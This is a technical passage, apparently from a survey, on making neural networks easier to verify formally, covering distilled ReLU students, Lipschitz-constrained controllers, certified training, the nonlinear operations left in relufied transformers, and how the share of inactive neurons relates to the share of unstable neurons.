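The speed-up with Neurify came from the smaller architecture, possibly helped by the new weights, and not from changing the activation function. Neurify only accepts networks with ReLU activations, and it ran on the original DAVE-2, so the teacher was already a ReLU network.

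Neuron count is a poor measure of size here. Dropping two fully connected layers removed only 1.5% of the neurons, and Neurify then proved every property, whereas dropping two convolutional layers removed 5.7% and left four properties unsettled. This is possibly because each fully connected layer mixes all of its inputs, which loosens the verifier's bounds for every later layer. Retraining may also have produced weights that are easier to verify. A student with the teacher's exact architecture would have separated the two effects, but Shriver and colleagues did not include one.

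### Students with a smaller Lipschitz constant

Retraining alone can indeed make a network easier to verify. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, gave the student the same architecture as the teacher and made it less steep. Their measure of steepness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

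holds for all pairs of inputs. They train with an upper bound on L, which they compute from the norms of the weight matrices.

Steepness matters because some verifiers need more sample points for steeper networks. ReachNN, a tool for verifying systems controlled by neural networks, replaces the controller with a polynomial and measures the difference between the two on a grid of sample points. Between grid points, it bounds the error by the controller's Lipschitz constant L times the size of a grid cell. A smaller L allows a coarser grid for the same error bound. For a controller with three inputs, dividing L by 10 cuts the number of grid points by a factor of 1,000.

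The student has two losses, where θ stands for its weights:

J_match = average of (s(x; θ) − t(x))²  and  J_lip = (L(θ) − L_target)²

A weighted sum of the two would need careful tuning, so Fan and colleagues compare their gradients at each step. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction (their dot product is positive), training follows the direction halfway between them, which should reduce both losses. If they conflict, training follows the matching gradient after removing its component along the Lipschitz gradient:

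g = g_match − (g_match · g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²) · g_lip

To first order, this step improves the match without changing L. Once the matching error is below a set tolerance, training instead reduces L, using steps meant to leave the match unchanged.

Fan and colleagues' main test was a simulated car that had to avoid walls and an obstacle and be in a target area at step 40. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. They queried the teacher on 100,000 sampled states in each training iteration and did not use the teacher's original training data.

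| Controller | L | Result with ReachNN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | Inconclusive from step 15 | 13 hours |
| Student | 100.0 | Inconclusive from step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Student | 13.1 | Proved | 1.3 hours |

The student with the smallest L turned more slowly than the teacher and passed closer to the obstacle, so it was easier to verify partly because it drove differently. This is acceptable if the engineer deploys the student, because the proof covers the route the student actually takes.

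Student and teacher both had ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output, so this was not a conversion to ReLU either. A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues does bear on the choice of activation. They trained ReLU, tanh and ReLU-tanh networks to imitate the same optimal controller for a simple system with two state variables, then tried to verify each type with a different tool. Sherlock, which uses mixed-integer linear programs and accepts only ReLU, verified all three ReLU controllers in 6 seconds each, with L at 8.3, 50 and 93.6. Verisig, which requires differentiable activations, gave no conclusive result for any of the three tanh controllers, even the one with L = 11.3. ReachNN verified the ReLU-tanh controller with L = 9.34 in 18 minutes but failed on the two with larger L.

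These results suggest that a ReLU student might not need a small Lipschitz constant if an exact encoding is available. However, the comparison is weak evidence for ReLU itself, because both the tool and the activation changed.

*Cocktail* (2021) later used the same idea to distil a mixture of several expert controllers into a single network with a reduced Lipschitz constant, because the mixture is too complex to verify easily. It reports that the student also used slightly less control energy than the mixture. Other training penalties directly encourage each ReLU neuron to stay stable.

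### Learning from robust teachers

For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is local robustness. *Adversarial training* searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains on the altered image. The resulting networks are accurate and resist known attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove anything about them. *Certified training* instead minimises an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes. The most common bound comes from *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which propagates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value through the network. Certified training produces networks that are easier to prove robust but less accurate.

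De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, combines the two by distilling an adversarially trained teacher into a student that gets certified training. The starting point is an existing method, CC-IBP, which calculates its loss from a mixture of two sets of margins between the correct class and the others:

m = (1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_IBP

Here m_attack holds the margins on an attacked image and m_IBP holds the guaranteed lower bounds. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds the term

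β · Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − hᵢ)², (uᵢ − hᵢ)²}

where hᵢ is feature i of the teacher, taken from its last hidden layer on the unaltered image. The values lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of a range for the student's feature, calculated with the same mixture of attack and interval bounds. The term penalises the largest distance from the teacher anywhere in that range.

The table shows averages over six training runs. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. The radius is the largest allowed change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

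| Dataset and radius | Accuracy, CC-IBP | Accuracy, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Distillation raised ordinary accuracy in all four settings and clearly raised certified accuracy in three. The baseline ran the same code with β = 0, so the comparison is better controlled than those for most language model conversions. One weakness is that De Palma tuned hyperparameters on the test images, as is common in this field.

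On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images with radius 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for one student and only 1.2% for its teacher, although the teacher's ordinary accuracy was higher (88.2% against 81.6% on the full test set). Nearly all of that gap comes from training with a certified loss, which makes the proofs possible. CC-IBP reached 63.5% without a teacher, so distillation added only about one point. The teacher mainly improves accuracy. Distillation also made verification slower, with an estimated 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set at this radius, against 20 hours for CC-IBP.

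There is some disagreement about what the student should copy. De Palma found that matching features worked better than matching class scores, with 64.60% certified against 63.65% in single runs on CIFAR-10. Melis and colleagues later found the reverse, with an advantage of up to 5.40 points for matching outputs. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · IBP loss

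For output matching, De Palma compared the teacher's scores with a mixture that included the student's interval bounds, at a temperature of 20. Melis and colleagues compared the teacher's scores only with the student's actual output on an attacked image, at a temperature of 1, and used the bounds only in the IBP term. These differences may explain why output matching worked for Melis and colleagues.

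In the main experiments of both papers, teacher and student had the same architecture and both used ReLU. Neither loss requires this. A GELU teacher could also supply class probabilities, or features if the dimensions match, so either method could be used to convert a GELU network to ReLU. An engineer who wants robustness proofs would then combine distillation with certified training, because a ReLU student trained by distillation alone may not be provably robust.

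### Smooth teachers and smooth equations

The clearest example of a ReLU student trained from a smooth teacher was made for private inference, which means running a network on data that the operator cannot read. *DeepShare* (2025) describes training a network with GELU gates and then using it as the teacher while its channels switch to ReLU over several epochs. The distillation temperature is 4 for classification. Because the switch happens channel by channel, the method combines swapping with distillation.

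The verification experiments above distilled smooth teachers into smooth students. Fan and colleagues distilled a tanh controller for the car into less steep tanh controllers. As L fell from 348.6 to 17.1, Verisig got further before stopping, from step 6 to step 18, but it never completed a proof. De Palma also distilled a tanh teacher into a tanh student on CIFAR-10, which raised certified accuracy from 47.4% to 49.4%. These figures come from CROWN, a faster but inexact method, because the exact verification framework used for the ReLU networks did not support tanh. None of these experiments directly tested conversion by distilling a tanh controller into a ReLU one and verifying both.

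A closer match comes from control problems, where the smooth function is a set of physical equations. In *LSNC-ReLU*, a benchmark in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, the task is to prove that a neural controller stabilises a drone moving in a vertical plane. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which measures how far the drone is from its target state. If V falls at every step from every state in a region that the drone cannot leave, the drone approaches the target. For a controller π and dynamics F, the condition is roughly

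V(F(x, π(x))) < V(x) for all x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂

The drone's real dynamics contain trigonometric functions. An earlier version of the benchmark, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), kept nonlinear operators for the dynamics. For the new version, the proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate F, which leaves ReLU as the only nonlinearity in the network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They did this even though their own verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes GenBaB and can handle smooth nonlinearities. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) had already used a neural network in place of a system's dynamics.

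The benchmark description gives no bound on the difference between the ReLU network and the real equations, so a proof covers an approximate drone. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, supply such a bound. They fit a ReLU network N to smooth dynamics f, with a loss that includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average. Then they prove that

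‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region

To do this, they divide the region into boxes. In each box, they replace f with its tangent at the centre plus a guaranteed bound on the remaining error. The Marabou verifier can then compare this linear function with the ReLU network. If Marabou returns a counterexample, they test it on the real f. If the counterexample holds there too, it disproves the bound being verified. Otherwise, the box needs to be split.

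As with the straight lines around a SiLU curve, halving a box's width cuts the error to roughly a quarter. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the largest system they handled had seven dimensions. The method would suit a small controller much better than an image classifier or a language model.

Given the bound, the original system behaves like N plus a disturbance no larger than ε, so any property that holds for N under every such disturbance also holds for the original system. Mathiesen and colleagues also apply the method to compressed neural networks, so it could in principle bound the difference between a ReLU student and a small smooth teacher.

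### Whether a proof carries back to the teacher

As with a swapped network, a proof about the student covers the teacher only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. Fan and colleagues avoid this requirement by deploying the student, so the network they verify is the one that runs.

If the teacher must stay in use, guarantees proved for the student often carry over to it only statistically. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, distil image-based controllers into small students that read the system's state directly. They compute the sets of states the system can reach under the students, then widen those sets by a margin estimated from sampled differences between student and teacher. The resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability for starting states drawn at random, so it can miss rare failures.

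Chen and colleagues compute the *approximate bisimulation error*, the largest output difference between two small ReLU networks, and reduce it from 0.107 to 0.069 by further distillation. *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) derives how many training samples are needed for a student's verified robustness to carry over to the teacher with high probability. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes checking simpler surrogates against parts of transformers on finite sets of inputs.

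## What stays nonlinear in a converted transformer

Unlike a distilled student, a relufied transformer keeps every operation of the original except the activation function. Each block still normalises its input, multiplies queries by keys and applies a softmax. None of these operations is piecewise linear, and neither are the gated feed-forward layers of Llama and Mistral. The mixed-integer linear encoding of ReLU is therefore exact for only parts of a converted language model.

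### One block, operation by operation

The table lists the operations in a transformer block after relufication. In attention, each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot products of queries and keys determine how much each token takes from the values of the others.

| Operation | Calculation | Piecewise linear? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its own size | No | Remove the division |
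| Query, key and value projections | Wx | Yes | |
| Attention scores | q · k | No | Attention pattern fixed by tokens and positions |
| Softmax | exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) | No | Sparsemax |
| Weighted sum of values | Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ | No | Attention pattern fixed by tokens and positions |
| Output projection, skip connections | Wx, x + y | Yes | |
| Plain feed-forward layer (Falcon, OPT) | D · ReLU(Ux + b) + c | Yes | |
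| Gated feed-forward layer (Llama, Mistral) | D · (ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | No | Plain layer |

The plain feed-forward layer is the clear success. Let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. While the same neurons stay active, the layer computes

D · S · (Ux + b) + c

which is linear plus a constant. There are finitely many choices of S, so the layer has finitely many linear pieces.

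A stack of piecewise linear layers is itself piecewise linear, but a transformer also has operations between its feed-forward layers that are not piecewise linear. The small vision transformers that Shi and colleagues verified use ReLU, but they also contain products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials.

### Gated layers are piecewise quadratic

The simplest gated neuron has one input x and uses it for both projections. It computes ReLU(x) · x, which is x² for positive x and zero otherwise. At x = 1, 2 and 3 it outputs 1, 4 and 9, whereas a linear function through the first and last points would give 5 at x = 2.

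For general weights, let the gate's pre-activation be g·x + a and the up-projection value be u·x + b. Wherever the gate is positive, the neuron outputs

(g·x + a)(u·x + b) = (g·x)(u·x) + b(g·x) + a(u·x) + ab

Llama's layers have no constants a and b, so only the quadratic term remains. The second derivative of this term along a direction d is 2(g·d)(u·d). Unless g and u are parallel, this is positive in some directions and negative in others, so the surface is a saddle.

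The curvature of different neurons could cancel when D adds them up, but not everywhere. Where the input crosses the boundary at which neuron i switches on, the second derivative of output k changes by

2 · D_ki · (gᵢ·d)(uᵢ·d)

The output therefore cannot be linear on both sides of the boundary unless one of these weights is zero or another neuron switches at exactly the same place and cancels the change. With ordinary trained weights, a gated ReLU layer is piecewise quadratic. Stacking two of these layers can produce terms of degree four, and each further layer can double the degree.

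The dReLU layers that Song and colleagues trained in Turbo Sparse, which apply ReLU to both the gate and up projections, have the same quadratic term wherever both projections are positive. The second ReLU does narrow the output range. If the gate's pre-activation is between −1 and 3 and the up-projection value is between −4 and 2, the product ranges from −12 to 6 with ReLU on the gate alone, and from 0 to 6 with ReLU on both.

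Replacing gated layers with plain ones would remove the curvature, but it may make the model worse. Queiruga (2026) argues in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* that the quadratic term helps explain why gated layers work so well. For a smooth function of one variable, doubling the number of neurons should divide the error by about four in a plain ReLU layer and by about eight in a gated one, and experiments came close to these rates. The advantage was smaller on functions of several variables and absent on a dataset of Californian house prices. The experiments used shallow networks to fit simple functions, so they give little idea of how much worse a language model would be without gated layers.

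### What the products do to solvers

A mixed-integer linear program cannot contain the constraint m = r · v when r and v are both variables. A solver can treat it as a quadratic constraint, but the subproblems that remain after fixing every neuron's sign are then harder. In a plain ReLU network they are linear programs, whereas in a gated network they are nonconvex quadratic problems, which are NP-hard in general even without integer variables.

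The alternative is to enclose the product between planes. If r has a range of width w_r and v has a range of width w_v, the best flat upper bounds on the product can still be too high by

w_r · w_v / 4

at the centre of the box. Halving the range of one variable halves this error. Halving the range of a SiLU neuron cuts its error to about a quarter, so a product needs more splits than a smooth activation for the same improvement. As with SiLU, no finite number of splits makes the enclosure exact.

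Conversion still helps with gated layers. If a gate's input stays negative over the whole input region, the gate outputs zero and the verifier can delete the neuron's product. If the gate's input stays positive, the activation becomes linear, but the product remains.

SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can handle plain ReLU layers with linear arithmetic. Gated layers need nonlinear arithmetic, which is far slower but still decidable, because Tarski gave an algorithm for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and order. A solver can also express normalisation in these terms, by writing a square root s of v as s² = v with s ≥ 0, and a quotient as a product. Softmax is the only operation in the table that needs an exponential. Constraints on a relufied transformer without softmax are therefore decidable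 in principle, though the algorithm would be far too slow for a real language model.

Branch-and-bound does better in practice than this suggests. Shi and colleagues tested four ReLU vision transformers with one or two layers, comparing splitting only the ReLUs with splitting every kind of nonlinearity. They first removed the test cases that a quick method could prove or an attack could refute.

| Vision transformer | Cases | Proved, no splitting | Proved, splitting ReLUs only | Proved, splitting everything |
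|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting the ReLUs gave nearly all of the gain, even though the products, softmax and normalisation were still handled as enclosures. For such small models and small changes to the image, an engineer may get most of the practical benefit of ReLU without making the rest of the transformer piecewise linear. The result does not show how the same models would perform with GELU.

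### Activations that jump

A gated neuron can be piecewise linear if its gate only switches the neuron on or off. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) describes such a unit, which multiplies a linear function by 1 when a second linear function is at least zero and by 0 otherwise. The output no longer curves, but it can jump when the gate switches. A ReLU gate avoids the jump because its value falls to zero before the neuron switches off.

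FATReLU, the cut-off activation that Song and colleagues used in ProSparse, also jumps, because its two linear pieces do not meet at the threshold t. For a pre-activation between l and u, with l < t < u, a mixed-integer encoding is

tδ ≤ a ≤ uδ,  z − t(1 − δ) ≤ a ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}

When δ = 1, the constraints force a = z and z ≥ t. When δ = 0, they force a = 0 and z ≤ t. Setting t = 0 gives the usual encoding of ReLU.

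With a cut-off activation, the constraints at z = t allow both a = t and a = 0, but the network outputs only t. A solver that picks a = 0 may return a counterexample that the network does not produce. ReLU avoids this because both cases give zero at the kink. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* relies on the same fact for LeakyReLU, which has a small slope on the negative side. The paper's verifier can use either case when a pre-activation is exactly zero.

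One remedy is to require z ≤ t − η when δ = 0, for some tiny η. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) encodes a step function this way, with η = 10⁻⁶. This removes the false case but also excludes every pre-activation between t − η and t, so the solver could miss a real violation there. SMT solvers don't need η because they accept the strict inequality z < t.

Jumps also weaken robustness itself. If a continuous network prefers the right class by some margin, a small enough change to the input cannot alter its choice. A network with jumps lacks this guarantee for an input exactly at a threshold, because an arbitrarily small change can move the output by a fixed amount. In ProSparse-7B, the threshold t is 0.01, so a neuron with an up-projection value of 20 jumps by 0.2. One jump probably matters little, but many neurons could cross their thresholds within one input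 region.

Tighter bounds help less with a cut-off than with a ReLU. As the range of a ReLU's pre-activation narrows around zero, the error of its linear enclosure shrinks to zero. Around a cut-off, the enclosure must contain both 0 and t however narrow the range is, so only splitting the range there removes the error.

### Normalisation and the ReLUs added after it

Llama's normalisation divides a vector x with n coordinates by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γᵢ:

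yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

Doubling x leaves the output of Llama's normalisation unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. A function with finitely many linear pieces could do this for every x only if it were constant on each piece, which normalisation is not. Falcon and OPT use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean first.

In the second stage of relufication, Mirzadeh and colleagues keep the division in normalisation and put a ReLU after it. A Llama 7B block has 11,008 gates per token and normalises a vector of 4,096 numbers twice, so the second stage adds 8,192 ReLUs, about 74% more. Splitting one of these ReLUs also leaves the next nonlinear step in place. Before attention, for example, the split vector still feeds both the queries and the keys, which the model then multiplies together.

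Not all of these extra ReLUs need splits. Llama's normalisation divides by a positive number, so only the fixed weight γᵢ can change a coordinate's sign. The added ReLU is therefore stable whenever the coordinate entering the normalisation keeps its sign. In layer normalisation, the sign also depends on the mean and on a learned constant.

Normalisation is probably the easiest of the remaining operations to remove. Liao and colleagues left out the division and kept only the learned weights and the subtraction of the mean, which makes the operation linear. On a small task, predicting when a car will leave its lane, their one-layer transformer was 98.3% accurate with this change and 98.0% with ordinary layer normalisation. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* describes BandNorm, a piecewise linear replacement, but recommends training the model to work without normalisation. In a GPT-2-sized model,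 this raised the loss by only 0.0087. Removing the division leaves a linear map that can fold into the next weight matrix.

### Attention

Attention is harder to replace because its products let one token's content decide what the model takes from another. If tokens i and j have vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, the score between them is

(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query. This is a product of two input-dependent vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model then multiplies those weights by the values, which also depend on the input.

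Sparsemax replaces softmax with a piecewise linear function. It subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

aᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

The value of τ makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 0.4 and 0, τ is −0.3 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the scores differ by 1 or more, the larger one gets all the weight.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax removes the exponential but leaves two products: queries with keys, and attention weights with values. The scores are quadratic in the layer's input, so the sparsemax weights are piecewise quadratic, and multiplying them by the values makes the layer piecewise cubic. Liao and colleagues therefore needed quadratic constraints even though their transformer used ReLU, sparsemax and linear normalisation, while a similar network without attention needed only linear constraints.

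Their encoding of the one-layer transformer had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables, even though only the last of the ten time steps could change. The solver Gurobi averaged 2,367 seconds on five test inputs and reached the one-hour limit on some of them. Better bounds on sparsemax and a search that started close to the original input cut the average to 223 seconds. The whole network had about 1,600 neurons, far fewer than a single feed-forward layer of Llama 7B.

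To remove the query-key products as well, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaces attention heads with small programs that compute attention weights from token identities and positions. For a fixed prompt, these weights are constants, so the path through the values is linear. This is a much bigger change than relufication because the attention weights can no longer depend on what earlier layers have computed.

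### Using ReLU inside the verifier

A verifier can also use ReLU to tighten its bounds on attention products without changing the model. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) does this in a tool called BuFFeT. An *abstraction* here is a simpler enclosure of an operation, and *refinement* makes it tighter.

Suppose x is between l_x and u_x, and y is between l_y and u_y. Two planes lie on or above the product xy throughout this box:

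P₁ = u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y  and  P₂ = l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

P₁ is a valid upper bound on xy because P₁ − xy = (x − l_x)(u_y − y), which is never negative in the box. A similar factorisation shows that P₂ is also an upper bound. If x is between 0 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the planes are P₁ = x and P₂ = 2y. At x = 2 and y = 0.1, xy and P₂ are both 0.2, while P₁ is 2.

The baseline method, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, always uses P₁. The smaller of the two planes is a better bound, and BuFFeT writes it with a ReLU:

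min(P₁, P₂) = P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂)

This bound has a kink, and carrying such kinks through many layers would multiply the number of cases. BuFFeT therefore replaces ReLU(z) with the line αz, which never lies above it when α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single plane:

(1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

Setting α = 0 gives the baseline. Lower bounds work the same way with the larger of two planes.

The optimised version of BuFFeT adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the guaranteed margin between the right class and the others, and stops as soon as that margin is positive. A faster, rule-based version chooses α = 1 if the upper bound on P₁ − P₂ has a larger absolute value than the lower bound, and α = 0 if it has a smaller one. However, Liu and colleagues' interval formula always gives two bounds with the same absolute value, as in the example, where x − 2y ranges from −2 to 2. The rule then doesn't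 determine which plane to use, so its measured gains may depend on how the code breaks ties or on tighter bounds than the formula gives.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten text classifiers with 140 queries each. They searched for the largest change to one word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, that they could prove harmless. The table shows the largest improvements over the baseline, but the slowdowns are averages for each model and dataset.

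| Version | Best gain, 1 layer | Best gain, 6 layers | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Little or none | 1.8 times | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| Optimised | Little or none | 3.6 times | 33.5 to 96.9 times |

On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The rule-based version sometimes did worse than the baseline, and the optimised version did so once. For the six-layer models, the optimised search averaged 11 to 16 minutes per query, against about 10 seconds for the baseline.

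The large gains in provable radius do not carry over to every measure of precision. In a smaller test that fixed the size of the change, the optimised version raised the guaranteed margin of a three-layer model by only 0.46% on average. A tighter bound on softmax, which Wei and colleagues published in 2023, raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

Blending the planes also predates BuFFeT, since Shi and colleagues used the same family of planes, with adjustable weights, in GenBaB. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with the 2020 method but not with GenBaB, so their gains do not show that BuFFeT improves on the best earlier verifier.

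BuFFeT complements conversion, since all the classifiers in its tests already used ReLU and normalisation without division. The inequalities hold for any product, so a verifier could also apply them to the gated layers of a converted Llama. Verification would still be inexact, because even the smaller of the two upper planes can exceed the product by a quarter of the box's area.

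## Inactive on typical inputs versus fixed over an input region

When a converted network is piecewise linear, the time an exact proof takes depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, which are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Papers on relufied language models instead report the share of activations that are zero on sampled text. The two quantities are related because a neuron that stays far below zero is both inactive and stable. But a network can have many zeros and few stable neurons, or have no zeros because every neuron is stable and active.

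### Zeros at points and signs over regions

*BitSparse* (2026) reports each layer's mean share of zeros over 256 batches of text and the lowest share in any one batch. Both figures cover only the inputs tested, and a single untested input in the region can make a neuron unstable.

The table shows four ReLU neurons at the centre of an input region.

| Pre-activation at the centre | Range over the region | Output at the centre | Stable? |
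|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 5 | Yes |
| −5 | −6 to −4 | 0 | Yes |
| −0.01 | −1.01 to 0.99 | 0 | No |
| 0.01 | −0.99 to 1.01 | 0.01 | No |

A layer whose neurons all had a pre-activation of −0.01 would output only zeros, yet a verifier might have to split every neuron. The verifier would not have to split any of them if every pre-activation were 5, even though the layer would then output no zeros.

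Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that one input that activates a neuron and one that doesn't are enough to show that it is unstable, whereas a proof of stability has to cover all inputs. They wanted to remove or merge stable neurons without changing what the network computes. Their algorithm first runs the training images through the network and rules out every neuron that is active on some images and inactive on others. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search for inputs that switch the remaining neurons, and declares a neuron stable only when the solver proves that no such input exists. In classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) trained with a mild penalty on the weights, they could remove about 20% of the neurons. They proved stability over all possible images, so the neurons they found are also stable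 in any robustness query.

A network can have the same share of zeros on every input while its active neurons keep changing. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) kept the k largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. An arbitrarily small change to the input can swap one active neuron for another, and a swap in an early layer can change which neurons are active in later layers. For a layer with random weights, they proved that any change in the input's direction above a certain size almost surely alters the set of active neurons, and that this size shrinks as the layer gets wider. They wanted this effect because the resulting jumps in the network's output hide the gradients that attackers use.

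### An exact test for the first layer

When each input coordinate can change by up to ε, a first-layer pre-activation stays within ε‖w‖₁ of its value z at the centre. It also reaches both limits. Changing every coordinate by dᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ) raises the pre-activation by

w·d = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

and the opposite change lowers it by as much. Writing r for ε‖w‖₁, the pre-activation takes every value from z − r to z + r. The neuron is therefore stable if |z| is at least r, and unstable if it is smaller.

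For example, if w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, then r = 0.1. The neuron is stable at z = −0.3 but not at z = −0.01, where the change d = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) raises its pre-activation to 0.09.

When a neuron has many inputs, the worst-case change in its pre-activation is much larger than the typical change. For a neuron with 784 input pixels (the size of an MNIST image), weights of ±0.02 and ε = 0.1, r is 1.57. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the pre-activation typically changes by ε‖w‖₂ = 0.056, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The worst case is 28 times as large. A neuron at z = −0.5 is therefore unstable, even though it would almost certainly stay inactive through millions of random trials.

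The test allows each coordinate to move by ε in either direction. A black pixel can only get brighter, so the exact test for images uses each pixel's own limits and finds slightly more neurons to be stable.

Regions of other shapes need a different norm. If the region limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, an inactive neuron stays inactive for all lengths up to its margin, |z|/‖w‖₂, as Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) show in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*. A group of inactive neurons is guaranteed to stay inactive only up to the smallest margin in the group. If three inactive neurons have margins of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, the guarantee covers all three up to a length of 0.05 and the last two up to 0.2.

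### From the share of zeros to the share of unstable neurons

A simple model shows how sparsity and stability relate. Suppose that a layer's pre-activations at the centre of the region follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that every neuron has the same r. Then

share of zeros = Φ(−m/s)

share unstable = Φ((r − m)/s) − Φ((−r − m)/s)

When the mean m is 0 and r = 0.5s, half of the outputs are zero and 38% of the neurons are unstable. Lowering m to −1.28s raises the share of zeros to 90% and cuts the unstable share to 18%. But if s then halves while r stays the same, and m changes to keep 90% of the outputs at zero, the unstable share returns to 38%.

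| Zeros | Unstable, r = 0.25s | Unstable, r = 0.5s | Unstable, r = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 38% | 68% |
| 70% | 17% | 34% | 62% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% | 38% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

In this model, more zeros reduce the unstable share, especially above 90%. Going from 50% to 70% zeros makes little difference, and doubling r can cancel the gain from going from 50% to 90%. The share depends on how densely the pre-activations cluster around zero, not on how many lie below it. For small r, the share is about 2r times the density at zero, which is 0.40/s with 50% zeros and 0.18/s with 90%.

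In a layer of 1,000 neurons, reducing the share of unstable neurons from 38% to 18% removes about 200 of them. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that each one removed halves the maximum number of cases, so removing 200 reduces it by a factor of about 2²⁰⁰. The remaining 180 still allow up to 2¹⁸⁰ cases.

The ratio r/s does not depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number multiplies z and r by that number too, so sparsity and stability don't change. A narrower distribution is a problem only if r doesn't shrink with it.

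This might happen in ReLU language models, since Mirzadeh and colleagues saw tighter clustering around zero in models trained from scratch with ReLU-like activations. The distributions alone do not show whether r shrank too. *SparseInfer* (2024) reports that the inputs to the gates also cluster near zero in the early layers of ProSparse models, which makes the pre-activations small. A fixed-size change in those inputs would then switch more neurons, but a change made earlier in the network might shrink along with the inputs.

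### Why bounds widen with depth

The first-layer test is exact because input coordinates can vary independently. A second-layer neuron receives values from neurons that all depend on the same input, so those values usually cannot all reach their worst cases at once. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) explains that deciding whether such a neuron is stable is as hard as verification, because its pre-activation is the output of a smaller network. Verifiers therefore use bounds that contain every value the pre-activation can take but are often too wide.

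Xiao and colleagues give a small example. An input x between 0 and 1 feeds two ReLU neurons with pre-activations 2 + x and 2 − x. Both are always active, and their sum is always 4. Interval arithmetic tracks only each neuron's range, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so it bounds the sum between 3 and 5. Suppose the next neuron subtracts 3.5 from the sum. Its true pre-activation is always 0.5, but its computed range is −0.5 to 1.5, which includes zero, so the verifier has to treat a stable neuron as unstable.

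The same loss occurs in general. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true range and the interval range have the radii

|W₂W₁| · ε  and  |W₂| · |W₁| · ε

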